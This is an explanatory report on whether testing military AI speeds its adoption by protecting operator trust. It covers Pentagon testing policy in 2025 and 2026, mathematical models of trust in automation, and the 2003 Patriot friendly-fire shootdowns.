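# Testing, operator trust and the adoption of military AI

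## The argument that testing speeds adoption

Armed forces test new equipment before giving it to the units that will use it. For decades this equipment was mostly aircraft, missiles and radar, but increasingly it is software with artificial intelligence (AI), such as programs that pick out vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets or draft plans. The US Department of Defense counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

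One argument for testing military AI is that it gets systems into regular use sooner. This is a reply to the many people in and around the Pentagon who see testing, which takes time, as one of the things that keep AI out of soldiers' hands. Users lose trust in a system that fails in their hands, and winning that trust back takes longer than testing would have. If this is right, even a force that cares only about speed has a reason to test.

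People usually put the reply in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs five claims to be true:

1. Systems that skip testing fail more often in use than systems that went through it.
2. The people who use them notice the failures.
3. Those people then trust the system less.
4. Because they trust it less, they stop using it, or their superiors forbid them to use it.
5. Winning them back takes longer than the test would have taken.

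Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. A force may skip the test and still field a system that works. An operator (the service member who uses the system in the field) may never learn that a recommendation was wrong. Operators may lose trust in a system but keep using it because orders require it or nothing better is available. A commander, who authorises the system's use, may withdraw it after a single accident, whatever the operators think of it. The Patriot missile batteries' shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 are examples of the kind of accident that could prompt this. The last claim compares two lengths of time, so the argument may hold for a two-week test but not for a two-year one.

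The argument is also about adoption. Fielding a system means delivering it to units for real use, while adoption means that those units use it regularly. An army can field a program to every brigade and find a year later that hardly anyone opens it. A test nearly always delays fielding, but its defenders promise a gain afterwards, in adoption. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a test slowed a programme and both be right, if one is measuring fielding and the other adoption.

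### What the tests are

Engineers use developmental testing while they are still building a system, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary users work with the system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, to show whether they can carry out their mission with it. For example, a developmental test might establish that a program finds tanks in photographs at the rate the contract requires, but it would take an operational test to discover that a tired crew misreads the display at night.

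The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the Air Force traditionally combines developmental and operational testing. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to the developmental testers. The Air Force clears it for fielding only after it passes both. The system must then reach initial operating capability, when an ordinary unit can use it effectively, and full operating capability, which for complex weapons may come several years later.

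The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that Congress created in 1983, oversees the armed services' operational testing of major programmes. It approves the test plans and reports its findings to the secretary of defense and to Congress. The office does not run the programmes it assesses, so it has no schedule of its own to protect.

The National Academies' committee concluded in its study that the Air Force's test procedures, which had served aircraft well for seventy years, fail when applied to AI. Developers retrain a model after fielding, so the version that passed the test may not be the version in use. The committee was also certain that fielded models would meet conditions absent from their training data. It therefore wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, with instruments on the fielded version to record how it behaves. Most people who argue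 that testing speeds adoption want a kind of testing that the Pentagon does not yet do well, and they are not defending the delays of the existing process.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do its job when mistakes would have serious consequences. Researchers measure this attitude by asking people about it. Reliance is the person's behaviour towards the system, such as following it, checking it, overriding it or switching it off, and may not match their trust.

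Suppose a decision aid (software that recommends, ranks or identifies, but leaves the decision to a person) labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. It gets 19 in 20 labels right in open desert and 12 in 20 in towns. An analyst who expects about that accuracy in each place has calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An analyst who expects 19 in 20 everywhere over-trusts it in towns. If she then passes on its labels without looking at the video, psychologists call her over-reliance misuse, or automation bias. A colleague who had a bad week with the system in a town and now ignores it in the desert as well shows disuse, which means not using a system where it would help. Another analyst may have a low opinion of the system but follow it anyway because the officer in charge insists.

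The over-trusting analyst in this example ought to lose some trust. If she stops believing the labels in towns, the force is better off, even though a survey would show less trust and a usage log would show less use. Losing trust does harm only when trust falls below the level the system's performance justifies. A good test might lower her trust by the same amount in advance, because she would learn about the 12 in 20 before she saw the program. That would not make her use it more in towns, but it might well stop her colleague from giving it up in the desert, since he would have known which places to be wary of.

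Perhaps the most defensible form of the argument is that testing tells people when to rely on a system, so that a failure in one setting does not turn them against it everywhere. The Pentagon's developmental testers have moved in this direction. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for them, lists calibrated trust among the things to test while a system is still in development, to "avoid costly rework".

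### Who makes the argument

Michèle Flournoy (a former under secretary of defense), Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz made this argument in October 2020 in *Building Trust through Testing*, a report from the consultancy WestExec Advisors. The organisers of a launch event summarised the thesis in Georgetown University's *Building Trust Through Testing*, writing that a robust system for testing military AI is critical to increasing trust in it and, "consequently, accelerating the deployment" of it. The three also thought that the Pentagon's testers were poorly equipped for AI. At the event, they called for more research, a body to coordinate testing across the department, and a framework that fits the amount of testing to the risk, according to *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET. Haines was more guarded,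 asking whether the department could meet high standards in a way that "actually promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it". She seems to have thought that testing could speed deployment if the department designed it well, but could also slow it.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and defence. In the commission's 2021 final report, the chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* warned that if AI systems "routinely" fail to do what their designers intended, or if nobody can predict them and serious harm may follow, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", Congress will not pay for them and the public will not support them. This warning about systems that keep failing, or that nobody can predict, is easier to believe than the claim that one bad deployment drives users away for longer than a test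 would have lasted.

The National Academies' committee wrote that Air Force crews accept a new aircraft or a software update from "a position of explicit trust", which the service's testers earned over seventy years. When a fielded system fails, crews expect those same testers to find the fault and fix it before the system returns to service. Their trust is therefore partly trust in an institution, and it helps a system return to use sooner after a failure. AI has no such record, and the committee thought operators would be hard to win over until it had one. The committee concluded that rigorous testing would significantly increase the Air Force's ability to field AI systems. The history of aircraft testing is consistent with this argument, but it does not show how much of the crews' trust came from the tests, because the committee also credits classroom training, simulators, practice flights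 and long familiarity, and aircraft had all of these at once.

For some years the argument was also official policy. According to GAO, the department's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy, presented trust as the way to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's job was to speed adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also reducing regulatory barriers.

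Kane and Chaudhry put the argument most bluntly in War on the Rocks in August 2026. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, they wrote, operators learn not to trust it, and "systems operators don't trust get bypassed in the field". They added that a commander "only fields what has passed a test they trust". The two claims are about different people, since a program that operators work around on their own initiative remains formally in service, while a commander who declines to field it keeps it from them altogether.

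Their article also contains a difficulty for the argument. Kane and Chaudhry warn, a sentence or two earlier, that generative models write so fluently, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, that operators may defer to them too much. That is a good reason to test. But operators who defer do not notice the errors, so they do not lose trust and do not stop using the system. Adoption goes ahead at full speed and the harm lands on someone else. Over-trust supports testing on grounds of safety, and the argument from speed needs the opposite reaction. (Kane and Chaudhry also report that Maven, the Pentagon's flagship system for finding objects in imagery, saw heavy use in 2026 even though its last published accuracy was below that of human analysts.)

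When Flournoy and her co-authors published, there was not much research on how operators actually react. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* (2020) explained that trust affects people's willingness to use AI systems and accept their recommendations, and reported that CSET had found important gaps in US military research on the role of trust in human-machine teams.

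### The case for fielding first

Pete Hegseth set out the opposing view in a six-page AI strategy that he signed on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". The strategy does not define "imperfect alignment", but it clearly implies that fielding a system that does not quite do what its users want is better than fielding it late. Hegseth listed test and evaluation, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing, among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he called barriers in those areas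 "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

It would be a mistake to read this as mere impatience. One can build a serious case on it, some of which goes further than Hegseth's text. Delay has victims too. If a program would help a unit spot an ambush, then every month on the test range is a month in which soldiers go without it, and that cost is certain, while the loss of trust that a test might prevent is only possible. (The strategy does not speak of lives lost to delay. It speaks of a race and of a wartime footing, and the step from there is short.)

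The case for fielding AI quickly also rests on learning. Hegseth wants to put AI "in operators' hands", gather their feedback within days instead of years, and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Real use reveals faults that testers did not foresee, a point supported by the National Academies' committee, which regards surprises after fielding as certain. Commercial models also change so fast that a long test may end after the tested version is out of date. The strategy also offers a partial answer to the problem of lost trust. It calls for many small teams to compete, and for the department to measure how much people use each system and decide what to keep funding mainly on that basis. Under this plan, when operators abandon a bad program, the department moves the money to a better one and does not need to win back trust in the program it has ended.

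Whether this works depends on what operators do after a failure. If they report the fault and try the next version, developers get what Hegseth wants. If they quietly go back to the old way of working, developers see usage fall and may not learn why. The plan also assumes that a bad experience with one AI system does not lower an operator's expectations of the next. If it does, a careless team's failures will also harm careful teams, and competition between them will not prevent this.

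The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The National Academies' committee endorsed a policy of "field to learn", in which users get a system early and their experience drives improvements, provided a certified team tests it with sufficient rigour first and each update also gets appropriate testing. The committee wanted the Air Force to lean towards a "more cautious—but not inherently lethargic" approach until it has more experience with AI. Hegseth's strategy also calls for continuous experiments in the field and more simulation. The camps disagree mostly about how much must be done before the first ordinary operator depends on the system, and who may decide that it has been done.

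### The setting in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has given speed more priority. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, roughly in half and gave the office seven days to do it. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

The strategy of January 2026 then created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy also told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for their latest models to be usable within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Thirty days leaves room for some testing, but probably not for the traditional sequence, in which systems can return from operational to developmental testing. Kane and Chaudhry call much of the barrier removal long overdue,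 but they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what now comes through. They add that it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They do not attribute the delay to operators' distrust, so it is not evidence for or against the argument that testing speeds adoption.

In June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. One of its four pillars is assurance, according to the law-firm summary in Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The AI that agencies rely on must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test it for security and reliability. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance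 and directs no funding to it, although it does order standard methods of testing.

GAO's October 2026 report examined the staff meant to do part of this work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest. Of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan, 29 were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

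GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. That may be a good sign, since a team that looks for risks will generally find some. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying for both camps, because the department has to monitor fielded systems both to learn from their use and to know whether operators are gradually abandoning them.

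These figures describe how much testing and oversight is available. They do not show whether any operator has stopped using an AI system. Evidence of that has to come from particular failures, service members' reports of their own trust, and experiments.

### What the evidence has to answer

In any case of lost trust, it matters who lost it, because the operators, the commander, the office that buys the system and the members of Congress who fund it may turn against it for different reasons. An afternoon with an engineer may satisfy a crew that has seen its radar misbehave but do nothing to reassure a general who would have to answer for the next accident. If the commander ordered the system off while the crews still trusted it, the case is more about authority than operators' trust.

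A failure supports the case for testing only if a test would have caught the fault. Some faults appear only in a combination of circumstances that no tester would have staged. Sometimes the testers had already reported the fault and the department fielded the system anyway. More testing would have done little to prevent those failures, though the department might have prevented them by acting on the results it had.

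Finally, the argument depends on whether crews' trust returned, and how soon. If crews went back to a system within a month of a software fix, a year of testing to avoid that month's gap would not have been worthwhile for speed alone, whatever it might have done for safety. If they stayed away for years, testing would be much easier to justify on those grounds. Use is an imperfect sign of trust, since crews can be ordered to use a system they still doubt.

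## When a test saves more time than it costs

The argument that testing speeds adoption compares a delay that is certain with a longer one that may never happen. An inequality shows what the comparison depends on. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers that go into it are invented. A test that takes T months speeds adoption if

T < p × d × f × D

where

- p is the chance that the system, without the test, fails in a way that breaks its users' trust
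- d is the chance that the test finds the fault behind that failure
- f is the chance that somebody acts on the finding before fielding
- D is the number of months of adoption lost after such a failure.

Suppose that p is 0.3, d is 0.8, f is 0.5 and D is 60. The three chances multiply to 0.12, so in 12 programmes out of 100 the test prevents a failure that would have stopped crews from using the system regularly for five years. The average saving is 7.2 months per programme, and any test shorter than that saves more time than it takes. If crews would come back after six months instead of sixty, the saving drops to 0.7 months, or about three weeks. If nobody acts on what the testers find, f is 0 and even a good test saves no time.

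These figures are averages, and a few programmes get all the savings. With a six-month test, the 100 programmes together wait 600 months and save 720, but 88 of them finish six months late and save nothing. A programme manager responsible for only one schedule will usually do better by skipping the test, even though the force as a whole loses time when managers do this.

The easiest of these numbers to improve is probably f. If developers fixed every fault the test found, the break-even point would double to 14.4 months without an extra day on the test range. A low f is a practical concern, since before 2003 the Army had test findings about the Patriot that it did not act on.

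A longer test finds more faults, so d depends on T, but each extra month usually adds less to d than the one before. With the other numbers unchanged, an extra month has to raise d by about 11 percentage points to save as much time as it takes. A sensible test may well achieve that in its first month but probably not in its tenth. If D is only 6, even a test that finds every fault must finish within four weeks to save time. On grounds of speed alone, the inequality is a reason to prefer short tests with a firm duty to act on the results.

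The argument depends mostly on D, which is also the hardest number to estimate. One estimate for armed ground robots is 10 to 20 years, which would justify a test of 14 to 29 months if the other numbers stayed the same. D should include only the months in which using the system would have helped, because a crew loses very little by avoiding a faulty system until somebody fixes it.

### Later learning and wider distrust

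The inequality leaves out the delay in user feedback that testing causes. If users get a system seven months later, their first complaints also come seven months later, and Hegseth's strategy relies on those complaints to improve the product. This loss is large when developers can rebuild a program within days of hearing from its users, and small when the design is mostly fixed. It is also smaller when the test is operational, because ordinary operators use the system during the test and developers can learn some of the same things from them.

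The inequality also omits a benefit of testing, because distrust of one system may spread to others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Although the assistant's accuracy differed between tasks, an estimate of its accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted an estimate 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

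That was a single assistant, but Biswas and colleagues also cite an experiment on separate systems by Richardson and others, in which people who had met one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) suggests that people judge an unfamiliar robot partly by their past dealings with its provider, such as a branch of the military. If this holds for soldiers, a system that loses 60 months to a failure might cause three others to lose 5 months each. D would then be 75 for the force but still 60 for the office that pays for the test, so that office would have too little reason to run it.

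### From Lee and Moray to a running count

For more than thirty years, researchers have modelled how trust changes with experience. Their models do not give a value of D for any weapon, but they suggest what makes it long or short.

John Lee and Neville Moray built an early mathematical model of trust in automation in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 after each trial, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). In Lee and Moray's equation, trust on any trial is a weighted sum of trust on the previous trial and the plant's performance and any faults on both trials, plus random noise.

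An operator's trust depends partly on their earlier trust, so a fault still affects it after the plant is running properly again. If 80% of a drop in trust carried over from each trial to the next, about half of the drop would remain after three trials without a fault. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reported that the effects of even a brief fault were spread over several trials.

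Lee also found that trust alone did not determine use. A model that combined trust with operators' confidence in their own manual control and with individual biases accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much they used the plant's three automatic controllers. In a later model by Gao and Lee, the preference for automation equals trust minus self-confidence. An analyst who can read drone video well may therefore drop a labelling program after a few mistakes, while a crew that cannot intercept a missile by hand may keep using a system it distrusts. D is likely to be longer for decision aids that do what operators can already do.

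Later models treat trust as a running count. In the version that Guo and Yang (2020) set out in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, an operator's trust is

trust = α / (α + β)

where α is the weight of good experience so far and β the weight of bad. Both start at values that reflect the operator's attitude before first use. Each success then adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount, which may be larger, to β. This is a Bayesian model. Someone who wanted to estimate a machine's reliability from its record, and who treated earlier opinions as a number of imaginary past trials, would update in the same way if successes and failures had equal weight.

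Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation given the same information. Guo and Yang attribute the improvement partly to the model's use of a running count, which makes an early failure change trust much more than the same failure after fifty trials. Lee and Moray's equation doesn't distinguish between the two.

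For most participants, a failure affected trust more than a success did. The model fit poorly for some participants whose ratings swung up and down, and four people reported almost no trust throughout, whatever the drones did.

### How many successes undo a failure

If a crew's experience adds up to 8 for successes and 2 for failures, its trust is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. One more failure, counted once, lowers trust to 8 out of 11, or 0.73, and four successes in a row bring it back to 12 out of 15, or 0.8. If the crew counts the failure three times, trust falls to 8 out of 13, or 0.62, and the crew needs twelve successes in a row to get back to 0.8.

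In general, a failure with weight w takes w × t / (1 − t) successes to undo, where t is the crew's trust before the failure. The more the crew trusted the system, the more successes it takes to restore that trust. At a trust of 0.95, a failure with a weight of three takes 57 successes. The weight could also be higher than three. Guo and Yang score every trial as a plain success or failure, but a crew is unlikely to weigh a missed truck and a dead friendly pilot equally. With a weight of 30, the crew in the earlier example would need 120 successes.

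When a crew has a longer record with a system, a failure lowers its trust less, but full recovery takes just as many successes. A crew with 80 on the good side and 20 on the bad also starts at 0.8, and a failure counted three times lowers its trust only to 0.78. If crews give up on a system when trust drops below, say, 0.7, the experienced crew keeps using it and the newer crew stops. Testing could also help here, because successful trials that operators have watched or taken part in may give a new system some of that record before its first real failure.

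The twelve successes must also come without another failure. If a system works nine times in ten and its users count every failure three times, their trust settles at 0.75, below the 0.8 they started from. It will stay near there however long they use the system, unless somebody makes it more reliable. (It is also lower than the 0.9 that would be calibrated trust, so the heavier weight on failures makes for permanent under-trust.)

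This matters for weapons that are seldom fired, because the models measure recovery in number of uses, while D is in months. At the pace of Guo and Yang's experiment, twelve trials take about seven minutes. Software that labels vehicles in drone video could get a dozen labels right in a single shift. A crew that fires a missile in earnest twice a year would need six years to reach twelve firings, and in peacetime it may never fire one in earnest.

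Crews can see successes accumulate faster in exercises and simulators, if they count them. But a crew may reasonably doubt that hitting a target drone over a cleared range shows much about how the system would perform in a crowded sky. Most of an air-defence system's correct decisions are also decisions not to fire, and perhaps nobody notices the success when it leaves a friendly aircraft alone.

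Rare use has two opposing effects on the case for testing, however, and they roughly cancel in the inequality. A weapon that fires a tenth as often takes ten times as long to win back trust, but it also has about a tenth as many chances to lose it. The effects stop cancelling when use comes in bursts, as it does in war. A battery may engage many targets in the first weeks of a campaign, make one terrible mistake, and then go for years without the engagements that could repair its record. On arithmetic alone, the case for testing such a weapon before the war looks fairly strong to me, provided the test can reproduce the conditions in which the weapon would fail.

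### Newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly casts doubt on the idea that one weight fits everybody. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people to supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for survivors, and to report whenever their trust rose or fell. They fitted one equation for periods when the swarm was finding survivors more slowly than its long-term average and another for periods when it was finding them faster. About a third of the participants were quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, 8% were the other way round, and the remaining 59% fell in between. If any member of a crew can insist on switching a system off, D may depend more on the crew's most sceptical member than on the average member.

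People may also update less often than a running count implies. In their experiment with the AI assistant, Biswas and colleagues found that stated beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as a Bayesian count would have moved them. When they reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), it turned out that 67.3% of the changes were exactly zero. People usually gave the same answer as before, and when they did change it, they moved nearly as far as the count predicted. (An unchanged answer may of course hide a small change that the person did not bother to report.)

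Participants were more likely to change their answer when the outcome was far from what they expected. For someone who expects a system to be right nine times in ten, a failure is much more surprising than a success. Failures could therefore shift trust more than successes, even among people who give the two equal weight once they notice them.

A running count also keeps old failures for ever, while some of the scores in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) give recent outcomes more weight, so earlier ones fade. After a thousand trials, one more failure hardly changes a running count, but it changes a fading score as much as it would have early on, if the person's level of trust is the same. Fading seems more sensible for software that changes every month, since last year's errors are poor evidence about this year's version. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume constant reliability, and that an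 hour of trials may not represent longer use.

### What the models leave out

The models depend on operators continuing to see the system work. In the drone experiment, participants kept receiving alerts whether or not they trusted them. A crew that switches its system off after a failure sees no new successes, so its trust may not recover until someone orders another try or arranges a demonstration. Distrust is easier to reverse while the system is still running. Lee found that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, which gave them a chance to see it improve. A commander who hopes to use a system again might do better to leave it running in the background, with people making the decisions, than to turn it off.

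Operators who trust a system too much miss its failures, and a failure that nobody notices probably gets counted as a success. In the simulations in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the team with the unreliable robot ended up with the highest trust and the worst performance. The people were simulated too, so the result shows only that this outcome is possible under plausible rules.

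Unnoticed failures also make p small, so the inequality can favour skipping the test even when the system is harmful. It is therefore unsuitable for deciding whether a system is safe to field. Webb and Hunt propose aiming for enough trust to carry out the mission, and lowering trust when a robot is badly suited to the task.

When commanders decide by order whether crews use a system, D no longer depends on the crews' trust. Such orders also make measurements of trust unreliable. *CRiDiT* (2026) estimates trust from a questionnaire, then keeps updating the estimate based on whether users accept or reject the system's advice. Soldiers ordered to accept the advice would therefore appear to trust the system more each day.

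What people hear after a failure also affects their trust. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a firefighting game in which a robot teammate refused a request for help. Average trust among 19 players fell from 8.11 to 4.26 out of 10, then recovered to 6.21 by the end. For another 19 players, the robot added that it had to help someone out of the building, and their average trust fell from 7.95 to 4.74, then recovered to 7.89. The game was identical for both groups after the refusal, so a model based only on successes and failures would predict the same recovery for both. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) addresses this by including the robot's messages, such as promises and explanations, in the model alongside the robot's performance.

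Finally, a count applies to one person, and service members change posts. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) comes closest to covering this. In its experiment, 15 pairs of people worked with two drones and told each other after every session how much they trusted the drone they had just used. In the paper's model, a partner's report shifts a person's trust more when the two ratings are far apart and when the person trusts the partner. Adding these reports reduced the model's error for both drones.

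Much the same could happen when one crew replaces another. D may be shorter than the count suggests if the people who saw the failure leave and the newcomers start afresh. But if they pass the story on, the newcomers will distrust a system they have never seen fail and that developers may have fixed before they arrived.

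## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what followed

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a van where a small crew controls the firing, and it reports to a battalion command post. In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three aircrew, and an American pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery. The military calls such mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces fratricide.

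The shootdowns considerably reduced trust in Patriot, and some of the consequences lasted for more than a decade. To that extent, the case supports the argument for testing. But Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, its crews had trusted it too much, and the Army's own tests had already shown some of the faults that contributed to the deaths.

Much of the public record comes from John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. He knows the system unusually well, but he had also warned the Army years earlier without success, which may colour his account.

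### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer tracks and classifies the objects that its radar detects, but the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces. At level 5, a computer carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. If an operator freezes or looks away, the battery holds its fire in semi-automatic mode but launches a missile in automatic mode.

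Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A commander facing a nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error, but Patriot covers lower and busier airspace, where objects are much easier to confuse. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, and operators had few chances to influence an engagement already under way.

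When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, it advised units not to use automatic mode. Hawley's early studies supported this caution. He considered the firing logic too "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

### How crews came to over-trust the system

The Army changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War, when it used Patriot against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no battery shot one down. The Army came out of the war very pleased with Patriot and began to rely on its automatic mode. (Scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had really stopped, so even the record behind this confidence was uncertain.)

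In 1992 Hawley reviewed the research on people and automation for the Army's air-defence community and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode in this way. He argued this to the people who developed the system and its training, without success, and set it out in an unpublished paper. After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and a senior specialist on the investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened".

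This is Hawley's own recollection of a compliment to his work. The version of the paper he and his colleagues published in 2005 discusses the 2003 war, so it cannot show exactly what he predicted in 1992. He probably did warn of over-trust, which researchers had already described in other automated systems, but it is less certain that he foresaw the details.

After 1991 the Army gave Patriot operators less training and used less experienced crews. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit Patriot to its users, describes an organisational culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

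Patriot crews seem to have acquired much of their trust in the system from instructors and commanders. Models that treat trust as a running count assume instead that people come to trust a system by watching it succeed. The crews' training consisted largely of drills, which the Army's board of inquiry later criticised for putting routine ahead of judgement. A crew that practises only the standard sequence has little chance to learn when the software is likely to be wrong. Operators can therefore over-trust a system before they have any real experience of it.

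### The three incidents

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, while around 60 Patriot batteries guarded against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Nine missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. Patriot had no general role against aircraft in this war, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

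Shortly before midnight on 22 March, two British Tornados were returning to an airbase in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, according to McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. (Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, dates the incident to 23 March.) As the second aircraft descended, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, and received no reply. Its crew fired in self-defence and killed both people aboard. The Tornado's crew had checked their IFF switches, and the British Ministry of Defence later presumed that the equipment was faulty.

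Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. Hawley gives less than ten seconds, while Ding quotes the British inquiry's figure of about one minute. Even a minute left little time to consult anyone, and the Defense Science Board found that a battery's links to other units were so poor that it could be "very much alone".

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. Ding writes that the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile but caused no casualties. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. The incident is therefore weak evidence that pilots distrusted Patriot, because a pilot who thought the radar was Iraqi would have fired regardless of his or her view of American air defence.

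After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units began putting their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This was supposed to allow a second look at the target. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. (Ding explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft.) The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered the batteries to return their launchers to ready status.

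The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a missile with a seeker to find the target in the final approach. With no ballistic missile in the sky, the seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the impact killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

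The standby procedure probably delayed the shot that caused this death, since a battery in automatic mode would have fired at the false track even sooner if its launchers had been ready all along. The director unintentionally ended that delay with an order that sounded like a preparation. Units had changed how they used Patriot, but its automatic mode still worked as before, and the new practice was safe only if everybody remembered that.

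An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and blamed the recommendation on hindsight. He believed the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Two ways to count the errors

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were fratricides. Ding counts 12 engagements and a fratricide rate of 25%, apparently because he includes the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. US units engaged ten objects as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. The only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

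However, two shootdowns in all 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board pointed out that Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to kill somebody.

Both counts are right, but they measure different things. A crew that sees a missile warning needs to know how often such warnings are true, and the war's only anti-radiation missile warning was false. A pilot wants to know the risk of flying through the area. A general might reasonably conclude from the 18% that Patriot could not be left to fire by itself, even though it left nearly every friendly aircraft alone. There were too few engagements for anyone to estimate its reliability with any precision.

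### Whose trust was lost

Few operators in these accounts stopped trusting Patriot and gave it up. The standby procedure is the closest example, but it is not entirely clear whose idea it was. Hawley attributed the wish for a second look to commanders in his 2017 account, but to crews in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). If commanders imposed the procedure, it shows their caution, and the crews may still have trusted the system as much as before.

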